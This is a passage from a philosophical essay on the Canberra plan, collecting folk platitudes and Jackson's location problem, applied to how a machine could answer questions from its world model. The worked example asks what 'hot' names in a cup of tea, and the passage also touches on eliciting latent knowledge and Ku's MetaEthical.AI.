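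The beliefs that matter therefore include ones that people would never volunteer. Lewis's example is a player who kicks a ball to a teammate. The player's body moved in such a way that, on a flat field with a ball in front of the foot and a teammate some distance away, the ball would have gone within the teammate's reach. Nobody would describe a kick this way, but anyone can see that the description is correct. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis says it is enough if an ordinary person "could recognise those principles as being something he believed all along" once someone had explained them. Lewis expected a systematic version of folk psychology to look much like the Bayesian theory of belief and decision, which most people have never heard of.

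We can draw out a belief that people hold but have never stated by putting it crudely and then looking for counterexamples. Lewis does this for colour words, starting from the claim that a red thing before someone's eyes typically causes an experience of redness. Under sodium street lamps a red car doesn't look red, but we don't conclude that it has changed colour, so we have to add "in normal light". A room where everything is purple can also distort what we see, so the surroundings have to be normal too. A brown patch on a television screen consists of coloured dots, none of them brown, so the viewer has to be at a suitable distance.

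Invented cases can test a belief further. Lewis imagines a purple people-eater that hypnotises everyone who looks at it, so that it always seems brown. He judges that it is still purple, because the same surface on anything else would look purple. So the platitude is about what a surface typically does, whatever it belongs to. A harder case, which Lewis credits to Saul Kripke, is "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it, so nobody ever experiences yellow from it. Lewis counts it as yellow only if it resembles the ordinary yellows closely enough to belong with them in a single property that isn't an arbitrary grouping. According to Elliott, Lewis accepted that some cases may have no answer, since an everyday theory doesn't need to settle puzzles that almost never arise.

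Frank Jackson turned judgements about possible cases into a general method. In *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, an exchange of letters with Mason and Stich, he points out that people wrote grammar books without any brain science. They did the hard work of asking which sentences speakers accept and looking for the pattern. Jackson distinguishes this pattern from the mechanism that produces it. Our brains locate a sound partly by comparing signals from the two ears, but someone who says that a noise came from the left isn't talking about ears. In the same way, a person who asks whether a patient is in pain isn't asking how the brain recognises pain.

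This assumes that there is a pattern to find. Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, describe a rival account from psychology, on which people categorize things by comparing them with remembered examples. On one version, recent experience affects which examples come to mind, so the same person might judge the same case differently on two occasions, and there would be no fixed set of beliefs to write down. Jackson could reply that any stable pattern will do, whatever produces it, but this doesn't help if the pattern is unstable. The problem is probably more serious for some words than for others. Judgements about whether a flash was lightning should hardly change from day to day, while Stich has speculated that many moral judgements come from remembered examples.

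Even when people's judgements form a stable pattern, we need to discard some as slips. Linguists already do this when someone rejects a long but grammatical sentence after losing track of it, and Jackson accepts the same rule for concepts. He adds that a person can get a case wrong by departing from how everyone else uses the word or from their own concept, and he thinks slips of attention and memory mostly explain the second kind of mistake.

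### Present beliefs or considered ones

Someone who discards slips is already replacing what people say with what they would say if they were more careful. Jackson goes much further for moral words. He defines them by "mature folk morality", the moral beliefs that a community would accept at the end of its debates. He expects these debates to converge, and thinks this expectation is itself part of ordinary morality. Stich and Weinberg doubt this, partly because many of their students say they are moral relativists.

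We could use considered beliefs for other words too. If people thought about tall buildings for a minute, they would drop the idea that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and the cluster would contain one fewer false belief. Dropping a false belief usually doesn't change what the word names. But suppose everyone in a village believes that lightning is a spear, that a god throws it, that it hits only liars, that it flashes in the sky and that a loud noise follows it. The first three beliefs are false, so by the villagers' present beliefs nothing is lightning, and the truthful answer to "Did lightning hit the barn?" would always be no. If they gave up those three on reflection, the remaining beliefs would fit the electrical discharge, and the answer could be yes.

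Nobody holds the considered beliefs yet, so someone has to predict them, and the prediction depends on what counts as reflection. If the villagers studied physics, they would come to believe that lightning is an electrical discharge. That belief would then be part of the role, and the definition would already contain what we were supposed to learn by looking for the occupant. It seems better to limit reflection to what people could work out from beliefs they already have and cases they can judge for themselves, so that the result is still an account of what they mean now. Reflection limited in this way may not be enough for the villagers, though, because they might need a scientist to persuade them to give up the god.

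### When the askers differ

Lewis noticed that colour words need more than general platitudes. "Red things typically cause experiences of red" has an exact counterpart for green and every other colour, so we need examples to distinguish red from green. English philosophers like to say that red is the colour of pillar boxes, but Lewis points out that pillar boxes are green in Ballybunion, Ireland. He would choose the diagonal stripe on the shirts of Essendon, an Australian football club that many English speakers have never heard of.

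Lewis therefore imagines that all English speakers are either "footy people", who know the red stripe on Essendon's shirts, or "rugby people", who have their own examples of red things. He ignores blood as a possible shared example. Neither group knows the other's examples, so no definition of "red" is common knowledge among all English speakers. Yet the two groups never misunderstand each other when they talk about colours. Lewis thinks the best explanation is that both definitions cover almost exactly the same things. The groups can communicate if everyone knows that each group has some definition and that the definitions agree. The definitions also have to refer to the examples as they actually are, here and now. Otherwise footy people would have to say that leaves would be red if Essendon changed its stripe to green.

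A machine could therefore use whichever list of platitudes the asker has. For most everyday words the choice would make no difference, but it matters when two lists pick out different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In his letters to Mason and Stich, Jackson allows that some people may insist that XYZ is water, and concludes that they have a different concept of water from his. On this view the machine should answer each asker according to their own concept.

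Jackson thought that differences like this were rare enough that philosophers could often rely on their own judgements. Stich and Weinberg quote him as favouring "serious opinion polls" when necessary. His example of fieldwork is a lecturer asking students about a Gettier case, in which someone's well-supported belief is true only by luck. Most students deny that this is knowledge. Stich and Weinberg object that students at elite universities aren't typical, that the lecturer has a strong view about the right answer, and that people hide disagreement in a show of hands.

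They and their colleagues gave people written questionnaires instead. In one question, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Of those with a European cultural background, 74% answered "only believes", but 57% of those with an East Asian background and 61% of those with an Indian or Pakistani background answered "really knows". Researchers who later repeated the question didn't find this difference, so the original result is weak evidence that "know" means different things to different groups. The criticisms of classroom polls don't depend on that result.

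Language models could make it much easier to collect beliefs. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can judge thousands of cases in an afternoon. In the SmartVault example, the human simulator was the reporter to avoid because it gives what a person would believe about the diamond, but people's beliefs are what we want when collecting platitudes. A model's training text includes physics textbooks, philosophy papers and many discussions of the Gettier case, so it may give an expert's answer instead of the common one. People also rarely write down what everyone knows. Anyone using a model for this would need to check a sample of its answers against those of a wide range of people.

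### Ignorance and error

The best-known objection to the method comes from Kripke, in lectures that he gave in 1970, and from Putnam. Their target was descriptivism, the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) separates two versions that Kripke discussed. On one, the description gives both the meaning of a name and what it refers to, and on the other it gives only what the name refers to. The argument threatens both, because it concerns reference:

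1. If the method is right, a speaker's word names whatever fits most of the beliefs that the speaker associates with it.
2. Some speakers associate too few beliefs with a word to single anything out, and others associate beliefs that fit the wrong thing.
3. These speakers still refer to the same thing as everyone else.
4. So the beliefs that a speaker associates with a word don't determine what it names, and the method is wrong.

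Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he believed the same things about both kinds of tree. But when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, and he could have been wrong about them.

Kripke's case of error concerns Kurt Gödel, whom most people know, if at all, as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel got the manuscript and published it as his own. The description would then fit Schmidt, but it seems clear that people who say "Gödel" aren't talking about Schmidt. McKinsey points out that this is also a problem for clusters of descriptions. A cluster helps when some of a speaker's beliefs are false of the thing they mean, but here all the speaker's beliefs are true of exactly one man, Schmidt, who isn't the man they mean.

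A defender of the method can start by questioning the first premise. Lewis uses beliefs that are common knowledge in a community, so it doesn't matter if one member knows very little. This helps when few members are ignorant, but most English speakers may know no more about elms than Putnam did. In *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, Raatikainen doubts that even a majority always knows the relevant platitudes, and notes that the ignorant person may be the philosopher trying to collect them. "Canberra plan" is a common name for defining a word by its role in common belief and then using science to find what fills that role.

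They do know that some people can tell trees apart. It is a platitude that elms are the trees that experts on trees call "elms", and this singles out elms even for someone who couldn't recognise one. The experts can't fix the word's reference by deferring to each other, but they can use what they know about leaves, bark and seeds. A machine that answers questions about elms would then have to find both the experts and the trees in its world model.

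Deferring to common opinion doesn't work as well for names. McKinsey reports Kripke's objection to defining "Gödel" as the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof. A speaker could still be referring to Gödel even if, unknown to the speaker, people had begun to attribute the proof to Schmidt. Lewis prefers a description based on where the word came from, such as "the place I have heard of under the name 'Taromeo'". The use of "Gödel" that reached us began with Gödel, whoever found the proof. Lewis calls this view causal descriptivism. He notes that Kripke's lectures briefly mention the idea and credit it to Robert Nozick, and he thinks Kripke refuted only the version of descriptivism that relies on famous deeds. An advantage of causal descriptivism is that it explains how we all know that a name refers to its bearer through a history of use, which Kripke's account treats as just a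 fact about names.

Lewis's 1970 remark that a historian may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means also relies on where a word came from. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* compares this with the name "Moses", whose meaning depends on the man at the start of the chain of uses that leads to ours. Lewis adds that if we forgot the history, we could all be mistaken about the meanings of words we use every day. This seems to conflict with his claim two years later that the meanings of words are common knowledge. Causal descriptivism partly reconciles the two claims, because everyone can know that a word names whatever stands at the start of its history without knowing what that was.

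The objection can also be treated as evidence for the method. Our judgement that people would still be referring to Gödel is about a possible case, the kind Jackson uses to draw out tacit beliefs. It shows that we already believe something about how names work, and that belief belongs on the list. Marshall's *Mary's Room and Stuff* introduces an interview with Jackson by mentioning the idea that Kripke, Gettier and Putnam were really doing experimental philosophy, the study of people's judgements through surveys and experiments.

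These replies haven't persuaded most philosophers. *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds* quotes Jackson, himself a defender of the description theory of names, as saying in 2010 that it is "still conventional wisdom" that the theory is false. Jackson also asks whether defenders who keep modifying the theory are improving it or only propping it up. If we can add a platitude for every counterexample, no counterexample can refute the method, but the method also predicts little about reference. This matters to a philosopher who wants to explain reference, but less for answering questions, where the list of platitudes only has to pick out the right thing.

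### Can the role be stated in the machine's terms?

Raatikainen distinguishes a formal version of the Canberra plan, which relies on Ramsey sentences, from an informal version, which only collects platitudes and looks for whatever fits them. Against the formal version, he argues that a Ramsey sentence can lose part of what the original theory claimed. For example, the theory that everything containing phlogiston burns has the Ramsey sentence "There is a property such that everything that has it burns". This is trivially true, because burning itself is such a property, so no evidence can count against it. Lewis's requirement of exactly one realization avoids this result, but Raatikainen argues that in a large enough world it can make the sentence false even though the original theory is true. These problems are worst for theories that make few claims about causes. The phlogiston example has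 only one clause, and a long list of everyday platitudes about what causes what should be much harder to satisfy by accident.

Raatikainen has a different worry about the informal version. Suppose John wants to please his boss, sees that the boss is at the meeting, and publicly agrees to the boss's proposal. Part of the role of John's desire is to cause him to agree in circumstances like these. But the boss may be in the room, on a video call or in an online chat, and there are many ways to agree. Raatikainen doubts that physics has any single description that covers all the ways of agreeing, or of being at a meeting. If so, we can't use physics to find what occupies the role, because nobody can state the role in physical terms. A machine whose world model described only molecules would have to find bosses, meetings and agreement among the molecules before it could look for John's desire.

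## Jackson's location problem

John's boss and the meeting are hard to find in a description of molecules because physics has no words for them. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson calls the general form of this difficulty the location problem. Anyone who tries to describe the whole world with a small stock of basic notions will leave out most of the words people use. For each missing word, they must either show where the thing it names is in the world they have described or deny that the thing exists. Jackson was mainly interested in physicalism, the view that a complete physical account would leave nothing out, but the problem arises for any limited vocabulary.

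The location problem is sometimes easy to solve. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, Jackson gives the example of a fuel gauge, which carries information about how much fuel is left in the tank. Philosophers disagree about exactly what this involves, such as how reliable the pointer has to be, but it has something to do with the pointer moving as the fuel level moves. We can describe that without using the word "information", so we don't need to add information to the list of the car's parts.

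### The entailment test

By Jackson's test, a thing has a place in an account of the world if the account entails the truths about that thing. An account entails a truth if the account could not be correct without that truth holding. For example, the positions of a set of points entail the shape they make, so a list of positions has a place for that shape without mentioning it. Jackson applies this test to shopping centres in *From H2O to water*. If physicalism is true, the physical nature of the world determines where they all are and which ones are biggest, even if nobody could calculate this from the physical facts.

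Passing the test doesn't show which part of the account a word refers to. Lewis imagines a grid of a million pixels, each light or dark. The picture they form is real, and it may be symmetrical, but a list of the pixels is complete without an entry for the picture or its symmetry. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures. Each set of them corresponds to a feature that exactly those pictures share, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ features. Even a grid of four pixels has 16 possible pictures and 65,536 features. Almost all of these are miscellaneous groupings that no one would ever name, but "symmetrical" refers to one of the exceptions. For Lewis, we pick out the right feature from all those the account settles by analysing the word's role.

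### From H2O to water

Jackson's standard example is a short argument about water:

1. H2O covers most of the Earth. (Known by science.)
2. H2O is the watery stuff we are acquainted with. (Known by science.)
3. Water is the watery stuff we are acquainted with. (Known by reflecting on what we mean by "water".)
4. Therefore, water covers most of the Earth.

"Watery" is short for the role that common beliefs give to water, which includes being a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes. The first two premises don't contain the word "water", so a chemist who had never heard the word could establish both. The third specifies only what a question about water is about, and adds nothing about oceans or molecules. The argument resembles Lewis's argument that pain is the firing of C-fibres, except that it ends with an ordinary fact about water instead of an identity.

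The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the argument is harder to state if we start from a complete fundamental description instead of a few selected facts. Some sentence in the language of physics, however long, would then state the very fact that water covers most of the Earth, but we would still need the premise that this sentence is true if and only if water covers most of the Earth. That premise depends on science, and Schwarz doesn't see how to split it into a part known by science and a part known by reflection. He thinks the problem is easier if the description associated with "water" includes a word like "our", because a claim about our surroundings adds something to the fundamental description.

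### What a complete description has to include

In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) specify what they think such a description must contain. They start with $P$, all the truths of a completed microphysics, including its laws. $P$ doesn't settle every ordinary question, so they add three more clauses.

$T$ is the clause "and that is all". $P$ describes every particle, but it doesn't rule out angels, which are not part of any physical theory. Chalmers and Jackson define $T$ by comparing possible worlds. World $A$ outstrips world $B$ if $A$ contains a duplicate of $B$ as a proper part and $B$ doesn't contain a duplicate of $A$. $T$ is the claim that our world outstrips no other world in which $P$ is true. A world with angels added to the particles outstrips the same world without them, so $P$ and $T$ together entail that there are no angels.

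Without such a clause, we can't show that only one thing fills a role. The butler in the detective story could work out that X is Plum because he had a complete record of everyone's movements. If his record covered only the six named guests, it would still show that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, but a stranger might also have been Body's partner in Uganda and met Mustard in the billiard room. To exclude this, the butler has to know that nobody else was in the house. Lewis treats such statements as part of physics. Physicists ask, for example, whether an electron responds only to certain forces.

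$I$ identifies the person asking and the present time, like the "you are here" marker on a map. Without $I$, we couldn't work out from a description of both Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ, which planet we live on, and so whether water is H2O.

The last clause, $Q$, gives every truth about what conscious experiences are like. Chalmers and Jackson include it because some ordinary words seem to depend on experience. To know whether tea is hot, for instance, we arguably have to know whether it is the sort of thing that causes sensations of heat. They don't assume that $Q$ goes beyond physics. If $P$, $T$ and $I$ already imply it, adding it makes no difference.

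Their thesis is that for any ordinary truth $M$ about natural phenomena such as water and life, we can know

$$(P \wedge Q \wedge T \wedge I) \rightarrow M$$

a priori, which means that no observation is needed to justify it. They argue for this in two steps. The four clauses imply the shape, mass, movement, composition and location of every large object, along with how it would look and feel to an observer. Physics can express most of this already, so the first step is largely a change of scale. In the second step, someone who understands the word "water" uses this information to judge which objects are bodies of water. Any remaining doubt would have to be about an illusion, a hidden difference in composition or something else that the description already excludes.

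No human could hold all this information, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine a "virtual world" machine. It stores $P$, calculates the large-scale structure of any region the user selects, and lets the user have the experiences described in $Q$. They think a person with no other source of information could use it to find out where the water is. This person would have more information than the viewers of the SmartVault, who see only what a camera shows, because they could also learn from the machine what the object on the pedestal is made of.

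### The same word in another possible situation

The description concerns the actual world, but people also ask what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the glass on the table contains H2O in two situations. In situation A, the actual one, H2O also fills the lakes and falls as rain. In situation B, XYZ fills the lakes and falls as rain instead. Someone asks, "If XYZ had filled the lakes, would there have been water in this glass?"

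The answer is yes if "water" still refers to H2O, the substance that fills the role in the actual world, when we talk about B. It is no if "water" refers to whatever fills the role in the situation under discussion, because in B that is XYZ. The table shows whether "The glass contains water" is true on each assumption.

| What "water" names | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| H2O, which fills the role in A | true | true |
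| XYZ, which fills the role in B | false | false |

In Lewis's terminology, each row of the table gives a proposition that the sentence expresses horizontally. Ours is the upper row, since A is actual. The sentence also expresses a diagonal proposition, which we find by judging each situation by what the word would name there. The entries from the top left to the bottom right give its truth values, so it is true of A and false of B. Jackson makes a similar distinction for single words. A word's C-intension gives what it applies to in situations we treat as merely hypothetical, and its A-intension gives what it would apply to if a situation turned out to be actual.

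In English, the wording often shows which reading a speaker wants. Someone who says "If XYZ had filled the lakes" is treating B as hypothetical, so for a word like "water" most philosophers since Kripke would answer yes. Someone who says "If it turns out that XYZ fills the lakes" is supposing that we have been wrong about our own lakes, in which case water is XYZ and the glass doesn't contain any.

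The table also shows why the water argument needs its second premise. "The glass contains H2O" is true in both A and B. It guarantees the proposition our sentence actually expresses (the upper row), but not the diagonal proposition, which is false in B. Someone could therefore know that the glass contains H2O without being able to work out that it contains water. Lewis adds a further truth that holds only where the sentence expresses the proposition it actually expresses. "H2O is the watery stuff" does this by excluding B.

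Lewis thinks that not every word refers to its actual occupant in every imagined case. He asks us to remember being in severe pain, then to imagine that some other state had filled the role of pain in us, with everything else as similar as possible. He doubts that we could tell the difference without a laborious investigation. But if "pain" always referred to its actual occupant, we wouldn't have been in pain in the imagined case, and we would surely have noticed. Kripke has the opposite intuition about "pain". Lewis also allows that the occupant may differ between humans and Martians, so a machine would have to know whose pain a question is about.

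### Block and Stalnaker's objection

Even if physics entails the truths about water, we might not be able to see this by reflection. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argue that facts about water and life don't follow a priori from microphysics, but that scientists can still explain both in physical terms. According to Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, the question matters partly because some arguments against physicalism depend on a contrast between consciousness and cases like water. If we can't derive the facts about water by reflection either, our failure to derive facts about consciousness doesn't show that consciousness is special.

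Block and Stalnaker give the example of boiling on Twin Earth, where "boiling" names a process in XYZ that looks like our boiling but differs physically. Given a complete description of H2O boiling, Twin Earth's inhabitants could correctly say that any H2O that did this would not be "boiling" in their sense. So, Block and Stalnaker argue, nobody there could deduce from physics and definitions that the H2O would boil. Chalmers and Jackson reply that this remark is about a hypothetical situation, as in the upper row of the table, and doesn't bear on what follows if the description turns out to be true of the speaker's own surroundings. Block and Stalnaker also argue that a person on Earth who knows no chemistry can't conclude from the same description that water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives somewhere like Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson agree, which is why they include $I$.

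Block and Stalnaker's other well-known example is ghost heat. Suppose every particle is as it actually is, but a non-physical substance also does everything that molecular motion does in causing heat. There would then be two sorts of heat, so microphysics alone doesn't imply that heat is molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson aren't sure this story makes sense, but if it does, $T$ excludes it. Block and Stalnaker anticipated this reply and objected that "nothing but this" isn't a claim of microphysics. Chalmers and Jackson agree, and say they never claimed it was.

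They also give up something that the water argument seems to require. Its third premise looks like a definition, and Block and Stalnaker argue that no definition of "water" will survive every imaginary case. "The unique watery stuff around here" fails, for example, because if two liquids shared the lakes equally we would probably say that there were two kinds of water. Chalmers and Jackson answer that reflection can lead from a description to a conclusion without any definition. When we read a Gettier case, we can tell that the person doesn't know the thing in question, although the description never uses the word "know" and philosophers had spent four decades failing to define it. Understanding a word, on this view, gives us the ability to say what it applies to once we have enough information. (Jackson is more hopeful than Chalmers that we can find good definitions as well.)

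Block and Stalnaker's remaining objection is harder to answer. They allow that we can judge imaginary cases from an armchair, but argue that our judgements rely on theories and standards of method, such as a preference for simplicity, that we have absorbed from our scientific culture. People with a different background might reasonably judge the cases differently. If so, the judgements depend on experience.

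Chalmers and Jackson ask what such a background belief, for example that the world is fairly simple, contributes to our judgements about what would count as water. We can also make these judgements about messy worlds, where the belief is false. If the belief affects our judgement about a messy world, it can't justify that judgement, because the description of that world rules the belief out. If it affects only our judgements about simple worlds, it adds nothing we couldn't work out from the descriptions of those worlds. They conclude that experience may explain how we acquired the concept, but that it isn't our evidence for the judgement.

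This seems right when speakers already have a settled way of using a word, but Chalmers and Jackson concede that they don't always have one. Doctors used "rheumatism" for a syndrome, found that several diseases caused it, and kept the word for the syndrome. They could just as reasonably have used it for the most common disease, and Chalmers and Jackson suggest that the word's earlier meaning may not have determined which use was correct. If it didn't, a machine could not work out what an earlier speaker's question about rheumatism was about, however much it knew about joints.

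Block published another reply to Jackson in 2019. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, from the same volume, Jackson argues that the disagreement is about words and concepts. If being water is the same property as being H2O, there can't be a gap between the two properties, because every property a priori necessitates itself. This may help a physicalist, but it doesn't help a question-answering machine, which still has to bridge a gap between words. For the same reason, it matters little to the machine whether people's background beliefs count as evidence or as part of what they mean. Either way, it can use them to work out what a person is asking about.

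### Atoms and autism

Another criticism, from Majeed's (2017) *Why the Canberra plan won't help you do serious metaphysics*, concerns words that stay in use while beliefs change. Majeed distinguishes two ways of finding a word's role. Canberra planners usually collect platitudes, while Jackson also sorts possible cases into those where the word applies and those where it doesn't. Majeed argues that neither method can settle what exists.

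John Dalton's theory took atoms to be indivisible and indestructible. If "atom" names whatever has the role Dalton gave it, then either there are no atoms or later physicists began using the word for something else. The usual reply is that something can deserve the name by fitting most of the role. Majeed doubts this always works, because later theories gave atoms an internal structure that Dalton's didn't have, and then changed that structure several times. He admits this case is controversial, since all the theories agree that atoms are tiny and combine to form compounds. His other example is autism, which American psychiatrists classified as a form of childhood schizophrenia until 1980, when they redefined it by behaviour. They presumably didn't think they had begun to treat a different condition.

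Sorting possible cases avoids this problem. It might show that people were always disposed to use "atom" for one thing if Dalton was right, and for something else if Ernest Rutherford's later theory was right. The result is a list of conditionals, and Majeed objects that we can't learn from such a list which theory is true. That is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to discover what exists by analysing words. It doesn't count against using the method with a machine, because the world model supplies the theory, and the conditionals are needed only to work out what "atom" refers to if that theory is right.

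### When the limited vocabulary belongs to a machine

Chalmers and Jackson stipulate that their description is true and complete, but a machine's world model may be neither. If the model contains an error, the answers can be wrong even when the translation is perfect. Suppose a machine represents the liquid in a tank as H2O when it is a clear acid. It could correctly work out that "water" refers to H2O, answer that the tank contains water, and be wrong. The entailment test shows what is true if the model is right, so checking the machine's answers requires checking the model as well as the translation.

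An incomplete model causes trouble mainly for negative answers and claims of uniqueness. A machine that has found one person in a building can answer yes when someone asks whether anybody is there. To answer no, it needs a small version of $T$, the claim that its model includes everyone in the building. It needs a similar claim to conclude that the thing it has found is the only one that fits a role. Chalmers and Jackson accept that observation alone doesn't rule out extras like ghost heat, and that we also appeal to simplicity. A machine would presumably also have to infer, with more or less confidence, that its model leaves out nothing relevant. It needs a version of $I$ too, since a map of every molecule in a café doesn't show which cup the customer means by "my tea".

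An accurate model can also lack the facts that the O-terms describe. The rules for the ticket gate were causal, so a model that recorded only which events occur together couldn't distinguish the latch from the lamp. Chalmers and Jackson suspect that for a few basic notions, including time and possibly cause, space and consciousness, no description that avoids the notion would be enough. If a model has nothing that corresponds to causes, we may not be able to recover them from the rest of it.

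They also limit their thesis to natural phenomena, leaving out psychological, social and evaluative matters. They think truths about people's beliefs and desires do follow from the full description, but they don't argue for this in the paper. They note that if these truths don't follow, many others probably don't either, including truths about money. A boss's authority over John presumably also depends on beliefs and intentions, so even if their argument succeeds for water, it doesn't show that a model of molecules determines who John's boss is.

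## Using the method to answer questions from a machine's model

It is easier to find heat among molecules than to find John's boss there, so a cup of tea is a good first case for the whole method. To answer a question from a machine's world model, we go through six steps:

1. Choose the word in the question that the model has no entry for.
2. Write down the platitudes about it.
3. Settle which other words in those platitudes the asker and the machine already share. These are the O-terms.
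4. Define the set of candidates, the things in the model that the word might name.
5. Score each candidate by how well it fits the platitudes.
6. Answer the question about the candidate with the best score, in words that the asker knows.

### What "hot" names in a cup of tea

Suppose a machine's model gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a café and in the flat above it, and a customer asks, "How hot is my tea?" The words to define are "hot", "cold" and "hotter". The machine needs a separate way to find the other things the platitudes mention, such as cups, skin and thermometers. "Touching" is fairly easy, because it means that molecules of one thing come very close to molecules of another. "Burn" is harder, because the machine has to recognise damaged skin. The thermometer might send its reading to the machine as a number. If someone ties "thermometer" to the wrong object,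 the mistake carries through every later step, so it makes sense to start with words that are easy to check.

The model has no entry for hotness, so the candidates are quantities that the machine can calculate from its entries. There are endlessly many, and we consider three. Mean kinetic energy per molecule is the average energy a molecule has from moving. Total thermal energy is the energy of all the molecules' motion added together. Density is mass divided by volume. In the table, the cup holds 250 ml of tea at 80 °C, and a bath upstairs holds 150 litres at 37 °C.

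| Platitude | Mean kinetic energy | Total thermal energy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot things burn you | fits | fails: the bath has over 500 times as much as the tea | fails: a cold steel spoon is far denser than tea |
| A hot thing and a cold thing left touching come to match | fits | fails: the tea still has far more than the spoon in it | fails: the spoon stays about eight times as dense |
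| Two equally hot cups poured together are no hotter | fits | fails: it doubles | fits |
| A thermometer reads higher in the hotter thing | fits | fails: it reads higher in the cup than in the bath | fails: it reads higher in hot tea than in cold tea, which is denser |
| Platitudes that fit | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Mean kinetic energy wins. Tea at 80 °C is at 353 kelvin, so the value is

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} k T = 1.5 \times (1.38 \times 10^{-23}\ \text{J/K}) \times 353\ \text{K} \approx 7.3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

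per molecule, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The customer has no use for this number. The machine therefore has to return to the shared words and answer that a thermometer in the cup would read 80 °C and that a large gulp would scald. Choosing the wrong occupant would change the answers. If the customer asked whether the tea was hotter than the bath, a machine that had settled on total thermal energy would answer no.

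The machine can fill in the table by running its model forward on imagined cases and checking each candidate against the results. The choice of cases matters. If we test only equal cups of tea, total thermal energy fits three of the four platitudes, because equal cups left touching end up with equal totals, and the cup with more energy burns you and gives the higher reading. It fails only when we pour two cups together. Another candidate, volume per gram, fits all four, because tea expands as it warms (liquid thermometers work on the same principle). To exclude it we need a case like the steel spoon, which ends up as hot as the tea but takes up about an eighth as much space per gram.

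Mean kinetic energy has exceptions too. In the thin gas several hundred kilometres above the Earth, it is often more than twice as high as in the tea, but so few molecules would hit your hand that they wouldn't burn it, and a thermometer shaded from the Sun would read far below freezing. It is therefore better to score each platitude by the share of cases in which it holds. Physicists also have a more general definition of temperature, based on how a thing's entropy changes as it takes in energy, which works better for the free electrons in a metal. If the list of candidates included this definition, it would probably score highest.

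Like the model that represented acid as water, this one may be wrong about the tea, for instance if it leaves out cold milk that someone just added. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. A truthful answer gives the actual value of the variable that the question is about, while an honest answer gives the value that the machine's own model makes most probable. If the model leaves out the milk and the machine answers "80 °C", the answer is honest but not truthful. Both definitions assume that the question already refers to a variable that the asker and the machine share. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the machine's model. For a word with an occupant, the first five steps connect the question to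 a variable in the model, so the honest answer about the tea is the one that the model makes most probable for the tea's mean kinetic energy.

### The heat and the machine's record of it

The candidates so far have been properties of the tea itself. The machine also has an internal record of the tea. If the record is a list of positions and velocities, anyone can calculate the average from it. In a neural network, the record would be a feature, a property of the network's internal activity that tracks something about its input, and nobody knows in advance which feature to look at. "Finding hotness in the model" can therefore mean finding the property that "hot" names in the world the model describes, or finding the feature that tracks that property.

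The platitudes don't literally apply to features, though they seem to, which makes these searches easy to confuse. No number inside a computer can burn anyone, so every feature would fail a literal test. Features can only be related to one another in ways that correspond to the platitudes. When the hotness feature is very high for an object, the network should also predict burns for anyone who touches it. When the network predicts what will happen to a spoon left in tea, the feature's values for the spoon and the tea should converge.

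Kaarel Hänni, who has developed a way of searching networks for concepts, argues that finding a model's representation of a thing can usually replace finding the thing itself, as long as we can recover the thing from the representation. For example, we can tell whether an object has charge from whether the model represents it as charged. We can then turn each relation between things into a relation between features. The model must also be right. If it is wrong, the feature gives us only an honest answer, such as what the model believes the tea's temperature would have been without the milk.

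We can also find the things in a model but fail to find their features. A network might predict thermometer readings well without any single feature that tracks hotness, even though the tea has a temperature. And as Daniel C points out in *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, seeing how active a neuron is doesn't tell us what in the world it corresponds to. To learn that, we have to vary the tea and watch the neuron. Even then, a feature that tracks what a person would believe about the tea might respond almost the same way as one that tracks its hotness.

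A feature might also track hotness without influencing the network's predictions, like the lamp on the ticket gate that lit whenever the latch was up. Hänni wonders whether a concept's features should also be connected in the right way within the network's calculations, but suggests that an accurate feature may be good enough if we only want to interpret the network. This seems right for answering questions, but such a feature could stop tracking hotness, as the lamp would stop tracking the latch if its bulb failed.

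### Finding the asker in the model

June Ku used the method to look for the asker's mind inside a model of the world. In 2019 Ku released MetaEthical.AI, a program that sets out in code how a machine could work out what people value, and introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The program is meant to give an AI an ethical goal, but it also has to work out what a person means, as a machine answering questions must. To make the philosophy precise, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

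The machine first looks for a decision algorithm, made up of degrees of belief, preferences and rules for choosing actions, that matches the brain's causal workings. The ticket gate shows what this match involves. Suppose the latch is up and someone pushes. We can use the mechanics to work out that the latch drops, then translate "latch down" into "state A". Or we can first translate "latch up" into "state B", then apply the rule that a push in state B leads to state A. Both routes give state A, so the mechanism carries out this rule. Ku requires the same agreement between brain states and states of belief and preference.

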